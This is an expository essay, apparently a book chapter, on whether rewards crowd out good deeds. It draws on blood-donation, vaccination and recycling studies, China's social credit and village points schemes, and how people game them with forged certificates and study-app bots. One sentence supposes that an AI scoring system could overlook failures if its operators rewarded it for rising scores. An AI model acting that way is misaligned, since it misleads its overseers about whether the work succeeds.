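Some of the extra blood collected at American blood drives that offered rewards would have reached the Red Cross anyway. *Will There Be Blood?* attributes a substantial part of the increase to donors who left neighbouring drives without rewards, and more donors moved when the reward was worth more. In *Rewarding Altruism?*, people also shifted the timing of their donations, so donations dipped briefly after the offer ended. An organiser who looked only at the drives with rewards would overestimate the effect of the rewards.

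Suppose a blood drive offering gift cards collects 20 extra donations while nearby drives lose 8. The blood service has gained 12, but the first drive's figures show 20. A system that revises its payments based on those figures would spend more on gift cards than they are worth, even if nobody cheated. But *Rewarding Altruism?* also found that people who heard about a reward brought others with them. Leaving out these recruits would make the reward look less effective than it was.

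People can also switch from one good deed to another. *Small Quasi-Cash Rewards* (Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert, 2025) describes a trial at the Belgian Red Cross in Flanders, which gives donors one €1.50 thank-you coupon for blood and two for plasma, the liquid part of blood. Telling donors about these rewards raised plasma donations by an average of 4.6 percent a month. A third coupon for plasma raised them by a further 7.1 percent, but blood donations at the same centres fell by 3.3 percent. The extra €1.50 therefore changed which kind people gave, but the two percentages have different bases, so they don't show whether the total number of donations rose.

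Bruers and colleagues also surveyed people about why such a small reward works. The answers suggested that donors may want to return a kindness, or may take the extra coupon as a sign that the Red Cross badly needs plasma. Either response is a form of crowding in. The second also helps explain the loss of blood donations, because a signal that plasma is urgently needed makes the need for blood seem less urgent.

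Researchers know much less about how people shift between unrelated good deeds. In a survey cited by IZA World of Labor, donors to one cause said they would otherwise have given about half as much to other causes. IZA World of Labor also describes "moral self-licensing", in which people who have done something good feel entitled to do less good afterwards. Measuring either effect requires data on many activities, and blood services record only one. The council would face the same problem if it paid for visits to Mr Holm but kept no record of who had stopped working at the soup kitchen.

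### Paying people to get vaccinated

Vaccination is a good setting for testing whether payments do lasting harm, because researchers can pay people to get one dose and then see whether they come back for the next. In a Swedish trial, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2021) found that offering money increased Covid vaccination. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues looked for damage to later vaccination, morals and trust in a follow-up, *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (2023), and found none.

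Huynh, Jacinto and Huynh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation*. They ran a priming experiment, in which researchers bring something to people's attention and see whether it changes how they respond afterwards. Both findings can be true. A reminder of payment may weaken people's wish to get vaccinated for its own sake without stopping them from getting vaccinated, because the protection is still worth having. The effect of the reminder may also fade before the next dose is due.

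A health ministry wants people to be vaccinated and has less reason to care about their motives, so it should give more weight to the Swedish follow-up. The choice is less clear for the council, which needs people to keep wanting to visit after its budget runs out.

Vaccination is also unusual among good deeds because it protects the person who gets it. The full title of *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation* continues *When Behavior is Driven by Mixed Motives*, and vaccination is a clear case. When people have selfish reasons to do something, doing it reveals less about their generosity, so a payment can do less damage to their reputation. Ines has fewer selfish reasons to visit Mr Holm, so the encouraging results from vaccination may not apply to her.

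### Why a middling reward can be the worst

The charity collectors in Israel did worse with a small payment than with none, while Belgian donors responded well to a coupon worth €1.50. Evidence from Swedish recycling may help to explain both results. Swedish shoppers pay a deposit on each drink can and get it back when they return the can to a machine. When the central bank withdrew the half-krona coin, manufacturers had to replace cans carrying a half-krona deposit with cans carrying a one-krona deposit. The change took three and a half years and went faster in some shops than in others. *Extrinsic rewards and crowding-out of prosocial behaviour* (2022) uses these differences to trace how recycling changed with the size of the refund. Its 20,370 monthly observations cover 485 shops over 42 months and summarise about 27 million decisions to recycle.

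Over this period, the refund that an average monthly recycler could expect rose from 9 to 18 kronor. As the refund rose, recycling increased, then fell, then increased again. The fall was equivalent to 89 million cans a year across Sweden. *Extrinsic rewards and crowding-out of prosocial behaviour* estimates that the refund would have to rise by more than 10 percent to make up for it.

Bénabou and Tirole's model of generosity and reputation produces the same shape. With the numbers used earlier and a payment of y, the pull of money and the pull of reputation together put average contributions above the average v by

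y + 4/(1 + y²).

| Payment | Pull of money | Pull of reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 3.96 | 4.06 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.6 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.24 | 4.24 |

The slope of the total is 1 − 8y/(1 + y²)², which is zero at payments of about 0.13 and 1.6. Contributions therefore rise up to 0.13, fall until 1.6 and then rise again. A very small payment hardly affects what observers think, and a large one outweighs the loss of reputation it causes. A researcher who compared payments of 0 and 1 would correctly report that paying more reduced contributions, while another who compared 1.6 and 4 in the same population would correctly report a large increase. Most experiments try only one or two amounts, so some of the disagreement between them may come from which amounts they tested.

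The recycling data do not establish that reputation is the cause. Few people are watching when someone feeds cans into a machine, so the explanation would have to be mostly about how recyclers see themselves, and the data do not measure their motives. A deposit refund also returns the shopper's own money. The new cans were not randomly assigned to shops, so other differences between shops could have affected the curve. The council would not know where on the curve its €8 and €12 lay, and the answer could differ between Ines and her neighbours.

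### What the pooled studies find

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, should be less sensitive to one odd choice of reward. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled experiments on paying people to conserve natural resources. The 2,894 participants used such resources in real life, and they made 44,540 decisions in experiments designed to resemble their real choices. Payments increased conservation on average, and conservation did not fall below its unpaid level after the payments stopped. Vorlaufer and colleagues are uncertain how widely this applies because the experiments have weaknesses. For instance, behavior in a game that ends the same day is weak evidence of how a forest owner who has received payments for ten years would behave.

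*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, a review of research on open-source programmers, pools correlations from surveys and platform records. In 11 samples with 2,560 people, programmers who were paid or wanted money enjoyed the work slightly more (a correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If money displaced enjoyment, they should have enjoyed it less. But companies may hire the volunteers who enjoy programming most, which would produce this result even if being paid then reduced each person's enjoyment. To tell whether payment reduces enjoyment, researchers would need to follow the same people from before their first payment.

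The same review gives a reason to distrust studies that ask people what they intend to do. Altruism had a correlation of 0.53 with programmers' intention to keep contributing, but only 0.21 with how much they contributed. For money, both figures were 0.25. Experiments that ask people whether they would give blood may therefore make altruism look more important than it is, and so overstate how much motivation a payment could destroy.

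*Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) gives reason to doubt the favourable evidence. It covers 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies of how incentives affect performance in areas such as blood donation, school grades and paid work. Imprecise studies tended to report larger benefits, which suggests that researchers or journals were leaving out disappointing results. After correcting for this, Cala and colleagues found an average effect close to zero in field experiments. Effects were slightly weaker for prosocial behaviour and grades than for work and games.

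This is a good reason to discount small studies that report large gains. It matters less for trials as large as those in Zurich and the United States, whose results do not depend on a lucky sample. An average effect close to zero also does not support the idea that payment usually backfires. The average could hide real effects in both directions, for example if different studies had sampled different parts of an S-shaped curve.

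### When payment is likely to do harm

Small rewards worked in Zurich and Flanders, and a $5 gift card helped in the United States, but a payment of 50 kronor (about $7) may have put off women in Gothenburg. The results for charity collectors and Swedish recyclers also give some support to the view that small sums are the most likely to backfire. How people interpret a reward probably matters more than its value. A ticket or coupon can seem like a thank-you, while 50 kronor for half an hour looks like a low wage. Familiarity may also help, since many American donors were used to getting something, but it can't be essential because the Zurich donors had never had a reward before.

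Strong existing motives are a better warning sign. In Zurich, the ticket had no effect on the most reliable donors, and the Senegal experiment found the largest falls among the most generous people. There is solid evidence that rewards motivate these people least. It is less certain that rewards discourage them, because the reliable donors in Zurich kept coming.

The effect of being watched by other people is less clear. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts more harm, and the charity option in Gothenburg fits that prediction. In many of the successful blood trials, participants did not feel watched by researchers, which might explain why the results differ so much from those of laboratory studies. However, the Israeli students whose friends could see them worked harder for a capped reward. Visibility can also become a motive itself. Among open-source programmers, wanting a good reputation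 correlated with effort at 0.35 on platforms that displayed points or ranks, and at zero on platforms that did not.

Ending a payment is less dangerous than the case of the fined parents in Haifa would suggest. After the payment ended, the Zurich donors, the vaccinated Swedes and the participants in the conservation experiments all behaved much as they would have without it. IZA World of Labor also describes a programme in rural India that monitored teachers and paid them for attendance. Their absences fell significantly and stayed lower afterwards. The main exception is the people who got surprise rewards from the Red Cross, who had no chance to think of the reward as part of a deal.

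Even when payment does not reduce the number of good deeds, it may make people less responsive to how much good each one does. Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, asked 31 people to choose repeatedly whether to accept a mild electric shock in return for a charitable donation of up to $20. In one phase they could also earn up to $10 for themselves. Larger personal payments made people accept more shocks, although a payment of $2 sometimes made no difference. But the size of the donation had less influence on people's choices when they were paid.

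People who started with the paid phase may also have remained less sensitive to the charity's gain after the pay stopped, but this finding comes from comparing two groups of about 15 people. In Senegal, the people who started without payment seemed to react worst to it, so neither experiment reliably shows whether a scheme should begin with payment or introduce it later.

### From one donation to a whole life

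It hardly matters for blood donation if payment makes donors less attentive to others' needs. Once a donor has passed the health checks, their blood is equally useful whether they came for a lottery ticket or to save a life, so blood services can count donations and ignore motives. By contrast, much of the value of Ines's visit depends on things the app assesses poorly, such as whether she stays late because Mr Holm has had bad news. If payment made her less responsive to how much he needed her, counting her visits would not show it.

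The length and reach of the council's scheme also matter. Most of the studies offered a reward once or for a few months, for an act that people perform a few times a year. Even the Chinese privileges, which lasted for years, rewarded only one kind of deed, so people could still be kind in every other way without a reward. An allocator that scored everything would remove that possibility. The Gothenburg students could show that money was not their reason by choosing the charity option, but Ines would have few ways to show this if every favour she did were recorded in the same account.

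Displacement would also work differently. When one blood drive offers gift cards, researchers can measure what neighbouring drives lose. If a system paid for all the good deeds it could recognise, people would shift their effort towards the deeds that earned the most for the least trouble and away from those it could not recognise, which nobody would be recording. A 15-month follow-up would reveal little about how people behave after payments end if they had been paid since childhood, because they would have no unpaid habit to return to.

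## A Chinese city that scores its residents

Some Chinese cities give each resident a single civic score for good and bad deeds, which might rise when someone volunteers and fall when they break traffic rules. China does not have a national score that AI cameras update in real time by watching everyone, though people outside the country often imagine it does. In some places, a person keeps count with only a pen and an old calculator.

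### Blacklists, credit reports and a few city scores

China's social credit system is a loose collection of schemes meant to make people, companies and officials obey rules and keep promises. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, divides it into four types:

- blacklists of people and companies that have seriously broken the law
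- financial credit reports run by the government
- commercial scores that technology firms use to predict whether someone will repay a debt
- city schemes that collect data on behaviour and combine rewards with punishments

Only the city schemes resemble the council's plan for Ines, and SCCEI counts them in just 19 of about 330 cities.

The blacklists have had much harsher effects than the scores. The best-known blacklist is for people who have not complied with a court judgment. The South China Morning Post reports in *The complex reality of China's social credit system* that, by the end of 2018, this blacklist had blocked 17 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.4 million attempts to buy tickets for high-speed trains.

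*China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the German research institute MERICS (updated May 2022), reports that the central government never planned a single score for individuals, and that cities using points to encourage behaviour beyond what the law required had ended their schemes or made them voluntary. It describes social credit as the least digitised of China's big monitoring projects, because it relies so heavily on people to investigate, report and decide.

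*Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) found that some cities claim to have complex models that assess people in real time, while others just add and subtract points. Xiamen and Fuzhou are at the more automated end. According to Digital Asia Hub, both cities use their own data to compute voluntary scores between 0 and 1,000. People in Fuzhou get 500 points for signing up and earn the rest through their records.

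China's social rating system may come to use more AI. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) covers a study by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University. Lin thinks AI could help governments find people who need support, as a platform in Anhui province already does by using shared data to identify people on low incomes. But he warns that without strict limits, the same detailed profiles could be used to monitor how people behave.

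### What the rules now allow

In March 2025, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, set out current national policy in *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*. The document lets suitably equipped local governments evaluate individuals and use the results to help decide whom to reward, but the evaluations may not include private information or anything unrelated to credit. Any penalty that takes away rights or adds duties needs a basis in national law or formal local regulations. City schemes can therefore continue, with more freedom to reward residents than to punish them.

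It is unclear what counts as credit. City schemes have often treated good deeds as signs of trustworthiness, though visiting a lonely neighbour has little to do with repaying a loan. In April 2026 the national planning agency and other departments issued a list of 14 penalties and a catalogue of 13 categories of public credit information, including court judgments, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026).

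The 2025 guidelines also called for a national social credit law and warned against using credit measures too widely. Officials had drafted such a law by December 2020, but *Social Credit System Development Law*, a page on NPC Observer, a website that tracks China's legislature, still listed it as "not yet enacted" in January 2026. It is also absent from the 2026 legislative plan, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026) revised in April. The plan does include, among the bills in preparation, a law to reward and protect people who step in bravely to help others.

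Local governments are making their own rules ahead of the national law. Chaoyang, a city in Liaoning province, passed the *Chaoyang City Social Credit Regulation* (2026) in June, and the province approved it in July. It has a chapter on rewarding people who keep their commitments and penalising those who don't. National policy has meanwhile focused more on companies and on correcting records. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reports plans for unified rules on assessing companies. New national measures, which a district planning office in Chongqing (2026) circulated in May, give people a right to have most bad records repaired once they have corrected the underlying problem.

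### Meritown's 389 rules

The most detailed account of a city scheme is *Trusting by Numbers*, by the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas (2024), which SCCEI summarises. They call the city Meritown to hide its identity. It has a million people. Its scheme has a reputation as a national model and covers a wider range of behaviour than any other in China. Liu and Rona-Tas studied the city's 2019 scoring regulation and 45 other policy documents. Between 2019 and 2022, they spent time in three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials.

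Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points and a grade of A. The regulation has 389 rules, of which 124 add points and 265 take them away. The eight grades run from AAA to D. People with an AAA get perks such as a discount on heating bills, while police monitor people with a D. Traffic police and banks supply some of the data, and staff of village and residential committees report everyday behaviour, such as how people dispose of rubbish. Residents can appeal against their scores online.

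These are some of the rules that SCCEI quotes:

| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| Taking part in disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| Doing 300 hours of volunteer work | +50 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Working as a private tutor while a public school teacher | −20 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |

All points go into one total, so very different acts can cancel each other out. A man who abuses his wife and then volunteers for 300 hours has the same score as a neighbour who did neither. Helping with disease control would earn twice as many points as the abuse loses. The score leaves out intent and circumstances, which a court would consider.

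Like the fine for late parents in Haifa, a published list of penalties can lead people to treat misconduct as allowed if they accept the penalty. In Meritown, people could even offset the penalty with good deeds. Someone who volunteered to make up for violence at home would look like a model citizen in the data, though SCCEI does not describe anyone who did this, and the law still applies to abuse whatever the abuser's score.

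Meritown limits this trading for 71 severe offences, which lower a person's grade immediately. A drunk-driving conviction, for example, takes someone from AAA to B however many points they have. Political behaviour makes up the largest share of the 71 offences, at 25 percent, compared with 10 percent for moral or ethical behaviour.

An AI allocator might judge each act much better than a list of 389 rules can, but it would still make the acts interchangeable if it paid for all of them in the same money. Suppose the council gave a resident €12 for a warm visit to Mr Holm and took away €12 for shouting at his own mother. Even if the model judged both acts perfectly, his balance would be the same as if he had done neither.

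### Penalties for complaining to the government

About a third of the behaviour for which Meritown deducts points was not already punishable by law. Local officials could therefore use the score to discourage behaviour the law did not forbid. They could also change the rules quickly. They added rewards for volunteering during a city campaign for civic engagement, and rules on masks and disease control during the pandemic.

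Some of these changes are easy to defend, since volunteers were useful in an epidemic. The penalties for petitioning are much harder to defend. Petitioners appeal to higher authorities when they feel that their local government has failed them. This is legal in China, but local officials often discourage it because it makes them look bad. Petitioning accounts for 67 percent of the political offences in Meritown's rules.

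The South China Morning Post visited Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, in early 2019, some months after the city had issued rules on petitioners. Residents lost 50 points for complaining near the site of a major government meeting, and petitioning in "sensitive areas" of Beijing brought an automatic D rating. They lost 10 points each time they complained repeatedly online "in spite". A man named Gao had sent more than 1,000 online letters about a two-decade-old medical dispute involving his mother. The city counted 95 offences in the three weeks after the rule took effect, took away 950 points and lowered his rating to a D.

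Gao's case matters for any system that pays for good behaviour, because whoever runs the system also decides what good behaviour is. The council could classify a complaint about its app as uncooperative conduct and dock Ines for making it. Being able to revise rules quickly would help a council close loopholes, but it would also make such penalties easier to impose. A more accurate model would only make the system better at finding people like Gao.

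### Who can earn the points

Meritown's rules gave urban residents many more ways to earn points than they gave rural residents. According to SCCEI, urban residents had 48 percent of the reward opportunities and faced 12 percent of the penalties, while rural residents had 6 percent of the opportunities and faced 28 percent of the penalties. These percentages describe the rules, not how many points people earned or lost.

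Government staff have more ways to reach the highest grades, but the city also watches them more closely. They can lose points for playing cards at work or having a bad attitude towards clients. Ordinary citizens mostly depend on small rewards, such as 2 points for 10 hours of volunteering. At that rate, someone who lost 10 points for being caught without a mask would need to volunteer for 50 hours to recover them.

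A larger study of another northern Chinese city suggests that unequal access goes beyond the written rules. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, calls the city Longshan. It draws on 2,362,201 participation records from 2019 to 2023, 135 interviews and ten months of observation. Residents could take part through a community channel, which brought low scores, or a city channel, which brought high ones. Most took part only occasionally, mainly through the community channel. A small group with better access took part often, mostly through the city channel, and earned the highest scores.

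The *dama*, a colloquial term for middle-aged and older women, were the most active group and had the highest scores. They had plenty of free time and strong connections with the people running the scheme. Party members with jobs came second because they had less time. Freelance or retired sanitation and maintenance workers also had time and had taken part repeatedly, but their scores were near zero. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground* attributes this mainly to their lack of connections.

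The finding about sanitation workers is the strongest evidence that the score measured something other than helpfulness. If free time were the whole explanation, these workers should have scored well. An AI allocator with no personal ties to the volunteers might treat the workers more fairly if it could observe what they did. But it would not help much if the city still paid more for activities done through one channel and people needed an invitation to join that channel. Ines might face a similar problem if the council paid extra for visits arranged through a volunteer club whose members all knew each other.

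### The village record-keeper

In the Rongcheng village of Jiakuang Majia, Yang Qiuyun was one of ten "information gatherers" who recorded good deeds. The South China Morning Post followed her as she took notes with pen and paper. She gave one man 2 points for spending eight hours installing a basketball hoop, and another 30 points for donating a television screen worth 3,000 yuan, about $445. Two villagers got 10 points each for having a son in the army in Tibet. High scorers received more rice, cooking oil and cash from the village committee, and praise on the village noticeboards.

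In Yang's records, four hours of work earned one point, and so did 100 yuan of donated equipment, so an hour of work was worth 25 yuan. Having a son in Tibet was worth as much as 40 hours of work or a gift of 1,000 yuan, even though the parents may have done nothing for the village. Probably no one chose these rates deliberately, but they rewarded people who could afford to give things. The man who gave the television earned 15 times as many points as the man who spent a whole day on the hoop.

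Recording by hand limited the scheme's reach. Yang had so much paperwork that she no longer had time to farm. She also said that nobody in her part of the village had lost points in the year since scoring began, even though the rules penalised littering and neglecting elderly parents. Perhaps everyone behaved well, but it seems at least as likely that Yang was reluctant to report people she had to live among. An AI system would eliminate the paperwork, and unless someone designed it to be lenient, it would probably record even minor offences such as littering.

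In the urban part of Rongcheng, a 15-minute drive away, few people on the streets had heard of the social credit system or their own score, although the government had promoted it for seven years. A taxi driver dismissed it as propaganda. A young shopkeeper whose shop was opposite a social credit noticeboard thought the system was for retired people with nothing to do. A score cannot change the behaviour of people who do not know they have one, so any effect the system had on the city must have come through the few who did know.

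That group included public employees. Wang Shuhong, a senior staff member at a Rongcheng hospital, said she drove more carefully because drivers now lost points as well as money for traffic offences. Applicants for permanent jobs at public institutions needed at least an A. In Meritown, public servants had to earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion, and from 2020 they could earn these only by volunteering.

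### Officials who avoided scoring the public

Officials in one Chinese city made only limited efforts to score the public. In *Hobbling Big Brother*, Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021) studied an eastern coastal city that they call City Z, and interviewed 23 people there in late 2020, including six officials working on social credit. They expected to find an advanced system because the government had named City Z a model for the policy. The part that dealt with businesses had made the most progress, and the part for civil servants had made less.

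Tsai and colleagues attribute this to the risks to officials' careers. The central government's 2014 plan required a complete system by 2020 but did not clearly define terms such as "credit" and "integrity". An official in another city asked the researchers to work out the definition and let him know. Officials could be punished or dismissed if their results disappointed the central government, so they chose easier goals, such as checking whether companies sell fake goods, which is less risky than telling the public who is a good person.

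Six officials in one city cannot represent the whole country, and Meritown's officials made a different choice. But career incentives could explain both choices. *Metricocracy* (Liu, 2025) describes fieldwork in a social credit bureaucracy where local officials and residents kept up appearances while privately admitting that the effort was futile. Officials collected data selectively and fabricated much of it. Liu argues that the system survives because it advances officials' careers. Chen and Grossklags add that the central government scores cities on how they carry out social credit, so officials also have an incentive to raise their city's score.

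If officials at Ines's council needed the scheme to look successful to be promoted, they might also prefer not to learn that visitors had stopped caring about Mr Holm. An AI system could have a similar incentive to overlook such failures if its operators rewarded it for rising scores.

### Whether residents welcomed it or changed

The claim that residents welcomed scoring rests partly on surveys. In *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit*, Liu finds broad support for some parts of the system and more limited support for others. Broad support for some parts is plausible in a country where people often complain about fraud and fake goods. But someone can approve of blacklists for fraudsters without wanting a village committee to score how they treat their parents. Some people may also hesitate to criticise a government policy to a stranger. The indifference in urban Rongcheng also makes it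 unlikely that most residents there felt strongly either way.

The evidence that scores changed behaviour is a little better. Wang's account of her driving is believable, and people will probably volunteer if their promotion depends on it. But we can't infer much about motives from either case. Drivers already faced fines for traffic offences, so losing points was an additional penalty, and a public servant who volunteers to get promoted may care no more about the people she helps than she did before.

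Longshan's 2.4 million records show who took part in scored activities, but they do not measure motivation. They also do not show what the same people did before scoring began, or whether they cut back on unrecorded favours to make time. Rewards and punishments operated together, so it is difficult to attribute a change to either.

None of these studies compared changes in residents' motives after scoring began with changes among similar people who had no score. Researchers could have done this by surveying villages that introduced points at different times and counting unrewarded as well as rewarded help. They could also have followed up with residents of the cities that MERICS says abandoned their points schemes, as researchers did with Zurich's blood donors, to see whether people kept helping after the schemes ended.

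## How people fake good deeds for points

Residents mostly spend village points on groceries. In Lianyi, a village in north-eastern China, they queue with points passbooks at a "morality bank" to collect laundry liquid and thermos flasks, according to Hulin's city government (2026). In Shanghai's Fengxian district, a household that passes a monthly inspection gets a 20-yuan shopping voucher. *Shanghai hands out cash rewards to residents* (Quan, 2024) describes an 86-year-old woman who paid for 60.5 yuan of groceries with half a yuan in cash and three vouchers she had earned by keeping her yard clean for three months.

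How much these rewards matter to people depends on how much money they have. In Xinqi, a village in Ningxia, a point is worth about 1 yuan. According to *How Does Points System Facilitate Rural Revitalization?* (2025), villagers earned 20,000 points in a little over a year, or about 26 yuan for each of the 767 households. But an 80-year-old veteran in Anhui province told Lucun township's government (2022) that he and his wife save more than 200 yuan a month at their village's points shop. Both are ill and live on income support, and they shop there by trading in cigarette ends, plastic litter and pesticide bottles they have collected.

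Dongguan, a city in southern China, uses points in school admissions for children who have moved there with their parents. For 2017, the Dongguan Education Bureau (2017) offered 2 points for every 50 hours of volunteering that the child and one parent had logged between them over three years, up to 20 points for 500 hours. Reaching the maximum took a little over three hours a week. Incomplete blocks of 50 hours earned nothing, so a family with 95 hours had a good reason to log five more. Siblings who applied together could each count the same parent's hours.

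Few people would forge a document to get a thermos flask, but more would be tempted to for a school place or a scholarship. Some people forge records or have software act for them, while others switch to whatever earns points with the least effort. Record-keepers can favour their friends, and officials can change the rules to suit themselves.

### Certificates for work nobody did

In July 2017, sellers on Taobao, one of China's largest shopping sites, offered forged volunteer certificates for 10 to 300 yuan. According to Sixth Tone's *Students Turn to Taobao to Shop for Volunteer Experience* (2017), one seller sent buyers to a website that put their details into an authentic-looking document. Many students believed that volunteering would help with university applications and scholarships. Taobao acted against the sellers, and a search for "volunteer certificates" soon returned nothing. A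 Taobao spokesman warned that other sellers might still be trading elsewhere.

Zhejiang Legal Daily (2021) recounts how a reporter for China Youth Daily bought a fake volunteering record in March 2021. The reporter contacted someone selling volunteer certificates on a second-hand trading site, who asked whether the certificate was for course credits, a scholarship or an application to study abroad. The reporter paid 220 yuan and within two days received a certificate for 70 hours of service at a marathon, or about 3 yuan for each hour of service the reporter had not done. When the reporter posed as a university teacher and asked the marathon's organisers to check the certificate, they confirmed that they had issued it.

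Here, checking with the issuer, the obvious defence against forgery, made a false claim look more reliable. A lawyer the newspaper consulted said the organisers needed to find out who was producing their certificates and verify who had volunteered.

National rules against this had come into force less than two months before the reporter bought the certificate. The Ministry of Civil Affairs (2020) required organisations to record what each volunteer did, where and when, and to count only hours actually worked. It also banned false certificates and introduced spot checks, the results of which are published. Organisations may use feedback from the people helped to rate a volunteer's work, but they don't have to, so a dishonest organiser can fill in every field without anyone asking whether the help was given.

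Dongguan relied on hours in a provincial database, so a paper certificate alone would not have earned a family points. A local office of the Communist Youth League looked up the hours and phoned the applicant. This system makes forgery harder but gives people a reason to get false hours into the database. In 2017, Sixth Tone reported that some sellers would also list a buyer's "experience" on Volunteer China, a website with links to the Communist Party. Volunteer China denied working with anyone who sold hours or certificates.

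### Software that earned points for studying

The best-documented example of automation comes from Xuexi Qiangguo ("Study the Powerful Nation"), a political study app that the Communist Party's Publicity Department released in January 2019. Users earn points by reading articles, watching videos and taking quizzes, much of it about President Xi Jinping, and can exchange the points for groceries, books or phone data. The app has the same problem as a scheme that rewards good deeds, although studying propaganda is not prosocial in the ordinary sense, because it can record what someone opens on a phone but not what they take in.

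Within two months, programmers had written software to do the studying for users. A reporter for The China Project's *To earn points on China's little red app* downloaded a free tool, logged in and went to dinner. In 40 minutes the tool scrolled through eight news articles and two episodes of a television show about Marx, and earned 17 points. The reporter had registered, without any check, under the name of a former chief executive of Hong Kong.

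Liang, Chen and Zhao (2021), in *The Platformization of Propaganda*, set out the daily limits on points:

| Activity | Most points in a day |
|---|---|
| Logging in | 1 |
| Reading, watching and using local channels | 25 |
| Quizzes with hints | 21 |
| Quizzes without hints | 6 |
| Saving, sharing, subscribing and commenting | 6 |
| Total | 59 |

Under these limits, a program that only opened articles and videos could earn 26 points a day. Some users complained online that their employers criticised or fined them for earning fewer than 30. People could pay a service to collect 40 to 50 points a day for them. Everything except the quizzes adds up to only 32 points, so these services must have answered quiz questions too. Most of the points available came from quizzes with hints that always led to the right answer, which weakened what should have been the best evidence of learning.

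The daily limits restrict how much a bot can earn, but they don't distinguish it from an honest reader. Requiring longer reading times wouldn't help much either, because a bot can keep reading sessions open for as long as required. Points seem to have become easier to earn. The China Project's reporter needed four minutes of reading for each bonus point, while Liang and colleagues later found that two minutes were enough. Such a change would raise scores even if nobody studied more.

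It is hard to tell how common this cheating was. Liang and colleagues collected 5,574 posts by individual users on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, over three weeks in late 2019. These posts show what some people did, but censors remove sensitive posts and users have good reasons not to confess.

### Moving effort to whatever earns points

Some Xuexi Qiangguo users raised their scores honestly, by spending less time sharing and commenting and more on everyday quizzes. Villagers can also choose how to earn points. *Reward system boosts communications, efficiency* (Li, 2023) reports that Zhu Lihua's household account in Meilin, near Hangzhou, once held more than 300,000 points, mostly from careful rubbish sorting. Villagers there had exchanged 8.69 million points for gifts worth 145,000 yuan, so her points were worth about 5,000 yuan. She had done nothing wrong, and the village presumably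 wanted its rubbish sorted, but her total is weak evidence of how much she helped her neighbours.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Before a village pays for litter-picking, the people who do the most may also be the ones who check on their neighbours, so hours of litter-picking are a fair guide to public spirit. Payment gives everyone else a reason to pick up litter too, and gives the helpful people a reason to spend less time on their neighbours.

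Suppose someone has ten hours to give, and an hour of caring for neighbours is worth 3 to the village while an hour of litter-picking is worth 1. If they split the time evenly, their work is worth 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20. The village then starts giving points only for litter-picking, and the person moves four hours to it. The hours that earn points rise from 5 to 9, but the value of the work falls to 1 × 3 + 9 × 1 = 12, even though nobody has lied and the litter has been picked up.

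In their 1991 *multitask* analysis, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when tasks compete for a person's time and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable tasks can do more harm than good. A weak reward, or a flat wage, may be better.

The same example can show why. Let x be the hours spent on neighbours, which leaves 10 − x for litter. Suppose the person enjoys each activity less the more they do of it, so that one more hour with neighbours is worth 10 − x to them and one more hour of litter-picking is worth x. Without payment, they stop moving hours around when these are equal, at five hours each. If the village pays p for each hour of litter-picking, they stop when

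10 − x = x + p, which means x = 5 − p/2.

The value to the village is 3x + (10 − x), which equals 20 − p. A payment of 8 leaves one hour for neighbours and produces the value of 12 given above. Smaller payments would do less damage, and the best payment is zero. If the village could also pay q for each hour spent on neighbours, the value would be 20 + q − p, so equal payments for both activities would leave the original split unchanged.

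This result depends on the person having only ten hours to give. If payment also persuades people to pick up litter during hours they would otherwise have spent at home, the village gains 1 for each extra hour. The village would need eight extra hours to make up for the four no longer spent on the neighbours.

A related weakness of Xinqi's scheme is that a villager who brings in an outside investor gets at most 50 points, or about 50 yuan. *How Does Points System Facilitate Rural Revitalization?* finds that the village became cleaner and better run but that industry and incomes hardly changed. Tidying a yard is easy to see and reward, but 50 yuan is a trivial payment for finding an investor. The favourable findings warrant some caution because half of the 22 interviewees were officials, village leaders or scheme coordinators.

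### Favours from the people who keep score

Xiangcun Ding is a smartphone app that assesses the morality of villagers in parts of Zhejiang province. In *Rating villagers' morality*, Wang, Sun and Li (2026) studied its use in ten villages in Jiande. They found that the system depends on supervision by local government and technical support from Alibaba, although the scores seem to come from an algorithm.

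Wang and colleagues also argue that villagers accepted the app partly because it resembled a familiar system, the work points (*gongfen*) used under Mao. Collective farms recorded members' labour in these points and used the totals to divide up what the farm produced. Xiangcun Ding extends this kind of accounting to moral conduct, which is much harder to count than a day's farm work.

Village scores usually depend on what someone decides to report. Sun and Yang (2022) report in *For orange growers, villagers, digitalization pays dividends* that officials and village committees evaluate residents on a similar platform in Huichang. Families gain credits for volunteering or for helping children and old people. In Yangqiao, a village in Zhejiang that the journalist Sophia Yan visited, residents could report their own good deeds as well as their neighbours' good and bad ones. They could earn 3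 points for "ardent dedication" to their jobs, a claim that would be hard to check and awkward to dispute. Jiande's agriculture bureau (2022) praises a "morality bank" in a village called Yangqiao, probably the same one, where people with more stars can get cheaper loans.

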